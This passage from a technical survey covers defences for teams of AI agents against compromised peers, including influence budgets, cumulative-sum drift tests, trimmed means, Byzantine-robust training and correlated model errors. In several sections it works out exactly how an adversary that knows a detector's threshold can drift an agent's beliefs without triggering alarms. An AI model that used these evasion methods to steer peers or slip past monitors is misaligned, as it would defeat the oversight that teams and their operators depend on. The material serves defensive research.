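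In the simulations, each library polls its peers about once every three months. It invites 20 at random from its list and needs at least ten valid votes. If at most three voters disagree with its copy, it keeps the copy. If at most three agree, it fetches a replacement from one of the voters who disagreed. Any other result raises an alarm, and people investigate.

An adversary can damage a library's copy only when that library calls a poll. It can't make the library call one sooner, so more computing power doesn't speed up the attack. Maniatis and colleagues also refuse to let peers accumulate reputation, because an attacker could "cash in" a good record with one valuable lie. After a successful poll, a library drops ten of the voters from its list and adds peers whose votes it has not counted so far, along with a few run by institutions it knows.

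The simulated adversary had unlimited computing power and as many identities as it needed. It took over some of the 1,000 libraries at the start, behaved well for up to 20 years to get onto other libraries' lists, and then attacked for up to 10 years. Maniatis and colleagues counted the damage as irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were bad. When each library refreshed up to 10% of its list with known institutions after every successful poll, an adversary that started with 34% of the libraries never caused irrecoverable damage, though it raised a reader's chance of finding a bad copy by 2.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the takeover itself. With a starting share between 35% and 40%, it caused irrecoverable damage in at most 12% of runs. When each library refreshed only up to 4% of its list, the adversary could cause irrecoverable damage with a starting share above about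 23%.

Journals are an easy case, because a library never wants its copy to change quickly. An agent needs to learn, and it may have minutes rather than months. The alarm is easier to apply to agents. If someone detects and removes a compromised peer within D rounds, the peer's influence is at most B + rD, where B is the budget and r is the refill per round. A budget of 0.5 with a refill of 0.05 reaches 1.5 after 20 rounds, so it protects the agent from three compromised peers only if someone stops them within about 20 rounds.

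### What budgets cost honest peers

The peer with the most to report uses up its budget first. An agent that watches for faults may find one every hour, while a compromised peer needs to win only one argument. Letting peers earn larger budgets through a good record makes this less of a problem for those who have one. Johnson's simulations with 100 agents give some support for weighting by record. Reputation weights raised the share of accepted entries that were correct by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under severe adversity. But the peers with the largest budgets are also the ones most worth compromising. When budgets are unequal, the sum of the f largest must stay below the margin.

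Budgets also block useful corrections. Suppose one peer has found decisive evidence that the agent is wrong. A budget of 1.5 lets the peer raise the agent's confidence in the true claim only from 1% to 4%. When a peer's budget runs out, the agent should therefore check the claim itself where it can, for instance by rerunning a test or opening the source document. What it finds counts as its own evidence and doesn't use up any peer's budget. If the check confirms the claim, the agent can also restore the budget the peer spent on it, but it shouldn't restore more than that, or a peer could build up extra budget by reporting easy truths.

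Checks cost time and run out as well. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, study robots that map an area together and can re-measure what a neighbour has reported, at the same cost as measuring a new spot. If each neighbour chooses its checks at random, the chance that someone checks a given report is at least

1 − product over the neighbours of (1 − 1/E)^s

where s is the number of checks a neighbour makes while the report is unconfirmed, and E is the largest number of reports it has waiting. Two neighbours with five checks each and ten reports waiting give at least 65%. In trials with four robots that a small language model controlled, neighbours checked 72% of the reports from the robot with the fewest neighbours. The formula's average minimum for those reports was 41%.

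Once the neighbours have used up their measurements, any later report enters the map unchecked. Anand and Pappas propose a deadline after which robots discard new reports, with some checks reserved until then. If each neighbour's reserved checks are divided by its waiting reports, and the results add up to 2.3, any given report has at least a 90% chance of being checked. With ten reports waiting at each neighbour, that takes 23 reserved checks between them, or seven for a 50% chance. Anand and Pappas did not include the deadline in their experiments.

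An adversary can also make honest peers spend their budgets. If a compromised peer pushes a belief up by 1.5, an honest peer uses 1.5 to push it back, and both budgets are then empty. Three compromised peers can therefore use up 4.5 of the honest peers' budgets. If a check has refuted the claim, the agent can reverse the change without deducting from anyone's budget.

Other systems deter agents from wasting others' effort. To call a poll, a LOCKSS library must prove that it has done more computation than it asks of its voters. Johnson limits how many disputes an agent may file in a given period and deducts reputation for those that fail, though his simulations never tested the limit. Such measures slow an adversary but don't stop it. In the LOCKSS simulations, an adversary that controlled only a few libraries could still raise a false alarm after about six months.

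High-stakes claims may need more evidence than the budgets allow. If an agent starts at 99 to 1 against a claim and acts only when it is 99% sure, its log-odds must rise by 9.2. That takes seven honest peers with budgets of 1.5 each, so a team of four agents cannot reach the threshold through discussion alone.

A separate budget for each subject helps in part. A peer that has used up its budget on formatting questions still has a full one for security, and it can't use credit earned on formatting to influence security questions. But a compromised peer also gets a full budget for every subject. If a conclusion draws on three subjects, one peer can add 4.5 in its favour, almost the whole margin, so the conclusion needs its own cap. For the few claims that matter most, the agent should require evidence from outside the team, such as a measurement it makes itself or a decision by the person in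 charge.

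## Detecting slow drift in one peer or one agent

A budget that refills only slows a patient adversary, so someone also has to notice the steady push and remove the peer behind it.

### Tests with and without memory

A test without memory evaluates each update separately. It might raise an alarm whenever a peer moves an agent's belief by more than 0.3 in one round, and it keeps no record of smaller changes. A test with memory carries a number forward from round to round. The best-known example is the cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

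Let d be a peer's deviation in one round, meaning how much further it moves the agent in a given direction than an honest peer would on average. The test keeps a running sum S, which starts at 0. In every round

S becomes max(0, S + d − k)

and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The slack k, which the test subtracts in every round, keeps small honest deviations from piling up. Because S never drops below zero, a peer can't build up credit through a long harmless period and spend it later. A second sum covers the opposite direction.

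Suppose an honest peer's deviations are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the average number of rounds until an alarm for a single-update limit of 0.3 and for a cumulative-sum test with k = 0.05 and h = 0.5. These averages come from standard results for independent, normally distributed deviations.

| Average push per round | Single-update limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
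| 0 (honest peer) | 741 | about 930 |
| 0.05 | 161 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small pushes about four times as fast as the simpler test, with slightly fewer false alarms. The simpler test detects a sudden large push slightly faster, so it makes sense to run both.

### The largest displacement without an alarm

The peers in the table push with random variation, which sometimes carries them over the threshold. An adversary that knows the test and controls its deviations exactly can avoid this. To find how far it can get, note that S after each round is at least S + d − k, since the reset at zero can only raise it. After T rounds, S is therefore at least the sum of all the deviations minus kT. If there has been no alarm, S is at most h, so

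sum of deviations ≤ h + kT

With k = 0.05, h = 0.5 and T = 100, the limit is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. The adversary can reach it exactly by pushing 0.55 in the first round and 0.05 in each of the other 99. If a per-update limit of 0.3 also applied, the adversary could still reach 5.5 by spreading the first push over two rounds. With the per-update limit alone, it could push 0.3 in every round and reach 30.

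The agent that put the odds against a claim at 99 to 1 would pass even odds after 82 rounds and believe the claim with 71% confidence after 100. A push of exactly 0.05 a round never raises S, so the adversary could continue indefinitely.

The limit h + kT has the same form as B + rT, the limit for a refilling budget, because the test and the budget track the same quantity. The balance left in the budget is h − S, the refill rate r is the slack k, and the rule that the balance can't exceed B corresponds to the test's reset at zero. At the limit, the test raises an alarm, while the budget refuses the update.

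This difference matters if the adversary doesn't mind being caught. A peer that pushes 0.3 a round sets off the alarm in the third round. If it takes ten more rounds to remove the peer, it will have moved the agent by 3.9, whereas a budget of 0.5 with a refill of 0.05 a round would have limited it to 1.15. But a wrongly refused update deprives the agent of information, while a false alarm takes up someone's attention. Software can use one running sum for both, raising an alarm at a lower level and refusing updates at a higher one.

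### Choosing the slack and the threshold

If honest deviations are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, each of the three settings below produces a false alarm about once every 900 to 1,000 rounds, according to a standard approximation.

| Slack k | Threshold h | Undetected after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.025 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 25.8 |
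| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In a long collaboration, a small slack with a high threshold gives the adversary less room to drift. With no slack, the test behaves like a budget that never refills, and honest peers eventually set it off too.

Raising the threshold can greatly reduce false alarms with little loss of protection. A team that tracks ten peers on 20 claims in both directions has 400 sums to watch. With a slack of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, it would get a false alarm every two or three rounds. Doubling the threshold to 1.0 would reduce that to one about every 350 rounds, and would add only 0.5 to the influence each peer can exert undetected. These figures depend on the bell-shaped distribution. Real messages probably include more outliers, which would make false alarms more frequent.

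Several compromised peers can also split the manipulation among themselves. Five peers that each push the agent by 0.05 a round move it by 0.25 a round without raising any individual sum. An additional sum for the agent's total change could detect this, but it would need a larger slack because it also includes the random deviations of all the honest peers. Its alarm would not identify the peers responsible.

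### What undetected attacks did to control systems

*Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) measures how far an adversary that knows a detector's threshold and stays below it can push a system per unit of time, and compares this with the average time between false alarms. Detectors are usually rated by the share of attacks they catch, which is always zero against such an adversary.

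Their adversary controls a sensor or an actuator (a device, such as a pump, that carries out commands). The detector predicts each measurement from a model of the physical process and tests the difference between the two. The adversary knows the model, the test and the threshold, and designs a new attack whenever the threshold changes. Against the cumulative-sum test, its best attack on a sensor is the one derived above, a jump to the threshold followed by a push equal to the slack at every step.

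Urbina and colleagues did part of their work in a room-sized water-treatment plant, where they first tried attacks that were not designed to evade detection. In one, a pump kept adding acid while reporting that it was off, and only the test with memory raised an alarm. That test detected every attack they tried, even with a simple linear model of the water's acidity.

The evasive adversary did much better. When the detector used a linear model and a test with memory, the adversary could take the water's pH below 5, which damages filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely. The detector's perfect record against ordinary attacks was a poor guide to how it would cope with an adversary that adapts.

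The team compared the two kinds of test on a water tank. The adversary reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, which kept the inlet open too long. The tank would overflow if the real level was 0.3 metres above the reported level when the reported level reached the shut-off mark. The test without memory let the adversary spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The test with memory prevented overflow at a threshold that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, with only about three false alarms.

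Tests with memory also did better on recorded data from a large American water utility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid, they lost this advantage only when thresholds were so low that false alarms came every few seconds. In the utility data, predicting one signal from another that closely tracked it further reduced the damage an adversary could do if they controlled only one of the two.

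The grid simulation also showed the value of correcting errors as well as detecting them. A controller that added up past errors and compensated for the total eventually cancelled the effect of a compromised actuator, though the frequency could still swing widely before then. It could not do this for a compromised sensor, because the errors it added up were then false.

Urbina and colleagues note that an adversary who controls every sensor and actuator may be able to keep the measured difference at zero while the system moves anywhere. They leave open how a system should respond automatically to an alarm, but suggest judging any such response by the harm it does when the alarm is false. That is a sensible standard for a team that might cut off an honest peer mid-task.

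### Gradual drift in simulated robots

Engineers can often write down how an industrial process should behave, but an agent may have to learn this from experience. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied how slow a drift has to be to escape detectors that depend on a learned model of that behaviour.

The study used four simulated robots that had learned to move in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each robot, a separate neural network predicted the next sensor readings, and the detectors monitored the size of the prediction errors. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and served as a fixed reference. After that, Hong added to the velocity readings a false amount that grew by a constant ε at every step.

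The first of three kinds of detector raised an alarm when smoothed prediction errors stayed unusually high, the second when the errors became more variable, and the third when errors exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of the normal period. For all three, the share of runs that triggered an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift strength, ε. The table gives the drift strength at which this happened for the first detector, with ranges where the result varied with the detector's settings.

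| Robot | Average prediction error without drift | Detection threshold for ε |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |

Hopper had by far the most accurate predictions and the highest threshold. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not lower the thresholds, because the detectors compare errors with their normal spread, which also shrank. A designer therefore has to measure a detector's sensitivity by adding drift on purpose, rather than infer it from the accuracy of the prediction model.

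The thresholds are less universal than Hong suggests. Runs ended 700 steps after the drift began, when a drift of 0.0003 per step had added up to 0.21. A weaker drift might have become detectable in a longer run. For Walker2d, the detectors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs even with almost no drift, which makes its threshold hard to interpret.

A test that collects evidence over time is useful only if it finishes before the harm is done, and with Hopper, a one-legged robot, it sometimes didn't. At a drift of 0.05 per step, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had raised an alarm, because the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. With a somewhat weaker drift, the robot could stay up long enough for an alarm, and with a much stronger one, the alarm came almost at once. Hopper was fragile to begin with, though, and fell in about half the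 runs even with almost no drift.

Hong also tried a false signal that swung back and forth every 100 steps, and no detector caught it at any strength. He concludes that no monitor based on prediction errors can detect this kind of drift. Most of the range he tested can't support this, because the oscillation was much smaller than the steady drift at the same ε. At ε = 0.01, the steady drift reached 7 by the end of a run, while the oscillation never exceeded 0.01. The result at ε = 0.5 is stronger evidence, because the oscillation was then larger than some steady drifts that the detectors did find. A peer that raises a belief before each decision and lowers it afterwards would produce similar swings.

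In this study, the cumulative-sum test raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. The test assumes that honest deviations keep the same average, but the average of the prediction errors changed. Hong calls the test fundamentally unsuited to such signals. A larger slack might have made it usable but would also have let more drift through.

In all these runs, the drift affected one agent's observations, not the messages from its peers. Hong leaves groups of agents to future work. The drift also followed a fixed schedule, while a compromised peer could adjust its messages to evade the detector.

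### Controller settings that pass every check

Choosing the right quantity to monitor can matter as much as choosing the right test. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses a vehicle whose steering controller gets its feedback gain from an AI agent. The gain determines how strongly the controller corrects deviations from the intended path. An adversary that has corrupted the agent changes the gain slightly in the same direction at every update.

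Before a new gain takes effect, the software checks that the vehicle will remain stable. It calculates the spectral radius ρ, which is roughly the factor by which a disturbance shrinks or grows per step in the long run, and accepts the gain if ρ is below 1. The check doesn't take earlier updates into account, so it accepts every update until one would make the vehicle unstable. By then the safety margin, 1 − ρ, is almost gone. A monitor that compares sensor readings with predictions doesn't help, because the predictions use the same steering commands that the vehicle receives, so a bad gain changes the predictions and the readings in the same way.

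Eslami and Yu derive a certificate, a number of updates for which the vehicle is guaranteed to stay stable after the drift begins:

guaranteed updates = (1 − ρ₀)/(κ × α × b), rounded down

Here ρ₀ is the spectral radius at the start and α is the size of each change. The number b measures how strongly a change in that direction acts on the vehicle, and κ measures how far such a change can shift its stability. In the example, the formula gives (1 − 0.854)/(9.62 × 0.002 × 3.733), or two updates. In simulation, the vehicle became unstable after 138 updates in one drift direction and 149 in another. The certificate is correct, but its limit is about 70 times lower than the simulated ones, which makes it too cautious to be practical in this case.

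They propose a change-detection test on the safety margin as a defence but have not yet tried it. The test might struggle with the attack they simulated, because the margin widened for a while about 55 seconds in before it closed for good, and a cumulative sum of its losses could have dropped back during that time. The distance between the current gain and the last one that a person approved would be a steadier signal. It grows by 0.002 with every update and reaches 0.276, a little over a quarter of the original gain, when the vehicle becomes unstable. A cap of 0.1 on that distance would have stopped the attack after 50 updates, though it would also block any legitimate retuning beyond the cap until someone approved a new reference gain.

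The safety margin also doesn't measure every danger. In another example, a single replacement gain passed the check with ρ at 0.908 but temporarily magnified disturbances up to 244 times, compared with about three times under the original gain. Eslami and Yu therefore propose a separate limit on this magnification.

### Baselines that move with the peer

All the calculations for the cumulative-sum test used a fixed baseline for an honest peer's behaviour. Many detectors instead update their baseline from recent behaviour, which lets an adversary shift the baseline as well as the agent's beliefs.

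Suppose the test's baseline for the average push starts at 0 and, after each round, moves 5% of the way towards the push just recorded. The adversary always exceeds the baseline by 0.05, the size of the slack, so S stays at zero. The baseline rises by 0.0025 a round and the push rises with it, from 0.05 in the first round to just under 0.30 in the hundredth. The pushes total 17.4 after 100 rounds, compared with 5.5 against a fixed baseline, and none exceeds the limit of 0.3.

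A fixed baseline prevents this, but it causes false alarms when honest behaviour changes. If a peer takes on a new role and its honest messages now move the agent by an average of 0.12 a round, S rises by 0.07 a round and the test raises an alarm about every eight rounds. The alarms continue until someone updates the baseline.

### Honest change and false alarms

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) includes an experiment on this problem in a different setting, where an organisation looks for employees who are about to steal data. The system collects evidence about each user over time and intervenes when the estimated probability that the user is malicious passes a threshold. Each of 25 detectors recommends an action, and the system usually follows the median recommendation. The tests used a synthetic dataset of 4,000 users, five of them malicious.

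In the experiment, honest users' behaviour changed on day 5, 10 or 15, as it might after a merger or a move to new software, while the attacks stayed the same. The system still found attackers within a limited time. But the earlier the change came, the longer the system ran with an outdated picture of normal behaviour, and the more honest users it flagged.

False alarms were a burden even before any shift. At the most sensitive setting reported, with three of the 25 detectors compromised, the system caught 28.3% of malicious users before they took any data and flagged 1.54% of honest ones. Because so few users were malicious, that amounts to about 62 honest users flagged and one or two malicious ones stopped in time. In a team of ten agents, even one compromised agent makes the proportion of attackers far higher, so alarms would be more credible.

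The paper suggests retraining the model of honest behaviour after a known event such as a merger. This is practical for agents too, because their roles, tools and underlying models often change on a known date. However, if a compromised peer is already manipulating an agent, retraining makes the peer's behaviour part of the detector's new baseline. An adversary could also wait to start until an announced change, when people expect alarms and are inclined to dismiss them. It would be safer to retrain on data from peers whose claims someone has checked independently.

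The study's guarantee of early detection has a further condition. If malicious behaviour adds evidence at an average rate of at least λ per day in log-odds, and never more than m in one day, the expected time until the system intervenes is at most

(distance to the threshold + m)/λ

For example, a system that starts at the true share of attackers, 0.125%, and intervenes at 75% has to move by 7.8 in log-odds. With m = 2 and λ = 0.5, the limit is about 20 days. If the adversary slows down until λ is 0.05, the limit becomes 196 days, and if its behaviour provides no evidence on average, there is no limit.

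The paper acknowledges that a patient adversary could steal slowly enough to stay within the normal variation of honest users. It argues that documented insiders tend to act on impulse. That may be true of resentful employees, but someone who controls a software agent can program it to wait.

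## Comparing peers with one another, in one round and over many

A baseline learned in advance goes out of date when honest behaviour changes. Other peers working on the same task provide a more current one. If every peer raises its estimate after a software update, the update is the likely cause, but if only one peer's estimate changes, that peer is worth investigating.

### Discarding the extremes

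Suppose seven peers each propose a change to a setting, and the right change is zero. Five honest peers propose −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and two compromised peers both propose the same increase, which may be large or small. The agent can combine the proposals by taking their mean, their median (the middle value), or a trimmed mean, which here drops the two highest and two lowest proposals and averages the other three.

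| Each compromised peer proposes | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.286 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The median and the trimmed mean almost remove the effect of an extreme proposal. With f compromised peers, both need at least 2f + 1 proposals. If a compromised peer's proposal survives the trimming, the f highest proposals, which the agent dropped, are at least as high. At most f − 1 of those came from the other compromised peers, so at least one came from an honest peer. The same argument applies at the low end, so the median and every proposal the agent keeps lie within the range of the honest proposals.

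An agent that hears from only part of the team can apply the same rule to its neighbours by dropping the f highest and f lowest values it receives. Here f is the largest number of compromised peers among its neighbours, and the agent needs at least 2f + 1 neighbours. The network must also carry enough honest information to each agent.

### Trimming beliefs

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach for Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Extensions to Byzantine-Resilience*, work out that network condition for agents trying to identify which of several explanations is true. "Byzantine" is the usual term for participants that may send anything, including different messages to different receivers.

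Each agent keeps a local belief, based only on its own observations, and an actual belief, which it shares. In every round, and for each explanation, it

1. updates its local belief with its latest observation;
2. drops the f highest and f lowest of its neighbours' actual beliefs;
3. takes the minimum of the remaining beliefs and its own local belief;
4. rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all explanations.

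An agent with fewer than 2f + 1 neighbours ignores them and uses its local belief.

Taking the minimum lets an agent with good evidence rule out a false explanation for everyone, because its belief in that explanation sinks towards zero and its neighbours' beliefs follow. Without trimming, any compromised peer could rule out the true explanation in the same way. Suppose three neighbours report beliefs of 0.7, 0.6 and 0 in the true explanation, and the 0 is a lie. The plain minimum is 0. With f = 1, the agent drops the highest and lowest values, 0.7 and 0, and keeps the 0.6.

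Mitra and colleagues prove that every honest agent becomes certain of the truth in the long run if the network satisfies one condition. An agent is a source for a pair of explanations if its own observations can tell the two explanations apart. For every pair, each group of agents that are not sources must have at least one member that hears from 2f + 1 agents outside the group.

Having 2f + 1 neighbours each is not enough. Suppose f = 1, and five agents without useful observations hear one another and two sources. Each has six neighbours, but only two are outside the group. If one source is compromised, the honest source's near-zero belief in a false explanation is the lowest value that each of the five receives. They all drop it, so they fail to rule out the false explanation. A third source would solve the problem.

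*Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Hypothesis Testing With Time-Varying Network Topology* (Wu, Carr and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to agents that meet only occasionally, such as drones on patrol. In the first version, an agent uses its neighbours' beliefs only when it hears from at least 2f + 1 sources at once. In the second, the agent collects beliefs over time until it has enough, and in simulations this version consistently reached the right answer sooner. Averaging the remaining beliefs, instead of taking their minimum, was faster when the drones' sensors were noisy and slower when they were accurate.

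Both guarantees cover gradual manipulation, since they hold whatever compromised peers send in any round. They hold because peers can't alter an agent's local belief and the sources keep making new observations. An agent that relies on its peers for the changes themselves lacks this protection.

### A bias inside the honest spread

In the second row of the table of proposals, the compromised peers propose 0.02, the same as the highest honest peer. Trimming still lets them move the agent by 0.01, more than the plain mean would. If the peers repeat these proposals every round, the agent moves by 1.0 in 100 rounds, although no proposal falls outside the honest range.

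Trimming limits cumulative influence when honest agents only average one another's positions and add nothing new. Their new positions then lie within the range of their old ones, so that range can't widen. No similar limit applies when agents add up proposed changes.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that this weakness affects every method that treats each round separately. They study distributed training, in which many computers, called workers, improve one machine-learning model together. In each round, every worker uses its own sample of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A server combines the estimates and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction.

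Their theorem covers any rule that would give the same result if someone shuffled the workers' names in every round. The median and the trimmed mean are such rules. To them, a steady push from one worker looks the same as random errors from a different worker each time. Let δ be the share of compromised workers and σ² the variance of honest gradients. With enough workers, there is always a training problem on which the remaining error stays at least proportional to

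δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here μ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model. A large μ means that honest gradients pull the model back strongly, much as honest inputs held back the centre of the network monitor. As μ approaches zero, the guaranteed damage grows without limit.

Comparing peers can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. When the server used medians, the model learned only the two most common digits, and its accuracy stopped at 75%. A trimmed mean did not have this problem. Rare but correct information is easy to mistake for an outlier, which is a risk for any team where only one agent checks for faults.

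### Remembering which way a peer pushes

The way around the theorem is to keep a history for each peer, but it has to include direction. *Adversary-as-Agents* (Dey, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for wireless networks that combines a trimmed mean with reputations. Each neighbour's weight in the average is its reputation, which shrinks every round in proportion to the distance between the neighbour's value and the agent's new value, when that distance is small.

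Like IPEK's credibility scores for vehicles, these reputations do not depend on the direction of a neighbour's errors, so a neighbour that is always 0.02 too high loses reputation no faster than one that is sometimes 0.02 too high and sometimes 0.02 too low.

Karimireddy and colleagues instead use momentum, a running average of each worker's gradients:

m becomes (1 − β) × new gradient + β × m

Random errors mostly cancel in this average, but a constant bias remains. Suppose honest gradients have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a compromised worker adds a bias of 0.05, which is easy to hide in a single round. With β = 0.99, the standard deviation of the honest averages falls to about 0.007, so the bias equals about seven standard deviations. It takes about 300 rounds for 95% of the bias to show up in the average, so the protection is weak at first.

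A compromised worker can report a false average, but it now has to fit within a much narrower honest spread. The server also clips the reports. It starts from the previous round's combined value v and calculates

new value = v + average over all workers of (m − v) × min(1, τ/‖m − v‖)

With a clipping radius of τ, each of n workers can move the combined value by at most τ/n per round. Momentum reduces the spread among honest workers' contributions, so the server can use a smaller τ without clipping much of the information they send.

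The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each honest worker's gradient is an independent estimate of the same true gradient, correct on average and with limited variance.
- The model's error changes smoothly as the model changes.
- The compromised workers are the same ones throughout training.
- For this form of clipping, at most 10% of workers are compromised.

Under these conditions, and with suitable step sizes, the bound on the average squared gradient eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The bound includes a constant of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce, so it is a poor guide to how many rounds a real system needs. In their experiments, however, clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack, even with five of 25 workers hiding their bias in the honest workers' noise.

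Fixed identities are essential because if the adversary could compromise a different set of workers in each round, the lower limit on the error would apply to every method, including those with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, which also addresses Sybil identities.

### SafeguardSGD

SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) propose in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, uses totals instead of running averages, because random errors add up much more slowly than a steady bias. In every round, the server

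1. adds each worker's new gradient to that worker's total for the current window of rounds;
2. picks as its reference a worker whose total lies within a set distance of the totals of more than half of all workers;
3. permanently excludes any worker whose total is more than twice that distance from the reference;
4. updates the model with the average gradient of the workers it still trusts.

The totals reset to zero when a window ends. The full method runs a short window and a long window at the same time. The allowed distance is proportional to the square root of the window's length, the same rate at which honest totals spread apart.

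For example, suppose the allowed deviation at round t of a window is 0.04√t. An honest peer whose influence is randomly +0.01 or −0.01 in each round has a typical total of 0.01√t, a quarter of the threshold. A compromised peer that always adds 0.01 has a total of 0.01t, which equals the threshold at round 16. The server excludes it just after that, at a displacement of about 0.16.

The comparison is less favourable for smaller biases, which take longer to stand out and do more damage in the meantime.

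| Constant bias per round | Reaches the threshold at round | Displacement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 0.005 | 64 | 0.32 |
| 0.002 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1,600 | 1.60 |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD on image recognition with ten workers, four of them compromised. Without compromised workers, the model would have reached 91.7% accuracy. When the four hid a common bias within the normal noise among honest workers, SafeguardSGD caught them all and the model reached 91.8%. The model reached only 21% when a median was used instead, and 33% with the best of the other earlier defences.

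Setting the thresholds required running the task beforehand on a worker known to be honest. The owner of a team of agents may not have such a worker, or a trial task that resembles the real one.

### An adversary that knows the threshold

An adversary that knows the rule can avoid exclusion by keeping its total just below 0.04√t, which requires it to push less and less as the window goes on. Its displacement is then about 0.4 after 100 rounds and 4 after 10,000, compared with 1 and 100 for an unchecked push of 0.01 per round.

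In training, this is usually tolerable. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that compromised workers below the threshold have a negligible effect on whether training succeeds, because honest gradients keep correcting the model. In their tests, four workers that stayed just below the threshold lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 89.3%, and the server caught none of them. On a harder set of images, accuracy was 60%, compared with 68% when the server caught workers that hid in the noise. On the easier images, a slightly stronger version of the attack sometimes led the server to exclude workers, and it did not measurably lower accuracy.

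A belief that flips at a fixed point, such as the one that starts 4.60 below even odds, has less protection. If nothing pulls it back, one peer just below the threshold flips it after about 13,000 rounds, and three colluding peers flip it after about 1,500.

Restarting the totals helps the adversary further. If each window lasts 100 rounds, a peer can gain 0.4 per window, or 40 over 10,000 rounds, ten times as much as in a single 10,000-round window. But short windows also have advantages. In one variant, the server readmits everyone at regular intervals, so a worker with a temporary fault can return. This variant also works when workers swap identities between windows, but not when they swap within one. A per-peer budget that carries over between windows would limit the repeated gains.

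### Why agreement is weak evidence

The proofs about training assume that honest workers make independent errors around the same correct value. Language-model agents often violate both parts of that assumption.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average across 71 models, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

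Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key are both marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' ratings of job applicants against human ratings. Models from different companies are therefore less independent than they seem.

How often these shared mistakes happen also matters for a team. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes several answers from each model and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. Its measure is the number of pairs in which both answers are wrong in the same way, divided by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose one model is wrong in two of five answers and another in three of five, always with the same mistake. Six of the 25 pairs share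 the mistake and 19 contain at least one error, so the measure is 0.32. The two models would score 1 on the measure that Kim and colleagues use.

Trimming can't remove an error that most honest peers share, and it may remove the peer that avoided the error. At SYM.BOT, where all three agents ran the same model, the median of their views would briefly have favoured the writing agent's departure from the plan.

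Honest agents may also differ for good reasons. In every round, a peer whose job is to look for faults might raise an agent's risk estimate by 0.01 more than its colleagues do. SafeguardSGD would exclude it just after round 16, as it would a compromised peer. Grouping peers by role would help, but a small team may have only one agent in each role.

In distributed training, honest workers compute each gradient from data the adversary can't alter. In a discussion, however, a compromised peer can also influence the honest peers that the target compares it with. It would be safer to compare the answers agents give before they read one another's messages.

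He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, set out what correlated errors mean for systems that act only after enough agents have approved. They consider N agents, of which up to f are compromised. The others follow the voting rules but may approve a harmful change by mistake. If at most e of them approve the same bad change, the number of approvals required, q, must satisfy

q > f + e

The system must also be able to act on good changes even when the compromised agents withhold their votes. If u honest agents also fail to approve a good change, q can be at most N − f − u. Requiring q > (N + f)/2 prevents the system from approving two conflicting changes.

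Consider a group of ten agents in which two are compromised and at most three honest agents make the same mistake. Requiring seven approvals works as long as no more than one honest agent fails to approve a good change. If six of the eight honest agents run the same model and could all make the same mistake, the group would have to require at least nine approvals. The compromised agents could then block every decision, because there are only eight honest agents, so no threshold works.

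Adding copies of a model doesn't help. If all copies together approve a bad change in 2% of cases, and there are enough of them to reach the threshold, the system will approve a bad change in at least 2% of cases however many copies it adds. He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes and identities can guarantee sound decisions unless something limits the honest agents' shared errors. Without such a limit, the system needs a reliable check or independent evidence from outside the vote.

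They propose estimating e from tasks with known answers and repeating the tests whenever a model, tool or information source changes, or typically after 30 days. Pairwise comparisons of models are not enough, because two teams with the same pairwise results can differ greatly in how often many members fail together. The test tasks also have to include difficult cases, because an adversary that knows which models a team runs can choose subjects on which they tend to make the same mistake. An estimate from everyday tasks would then be too low.

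## Stored memory: limits by source, and undoing past influence

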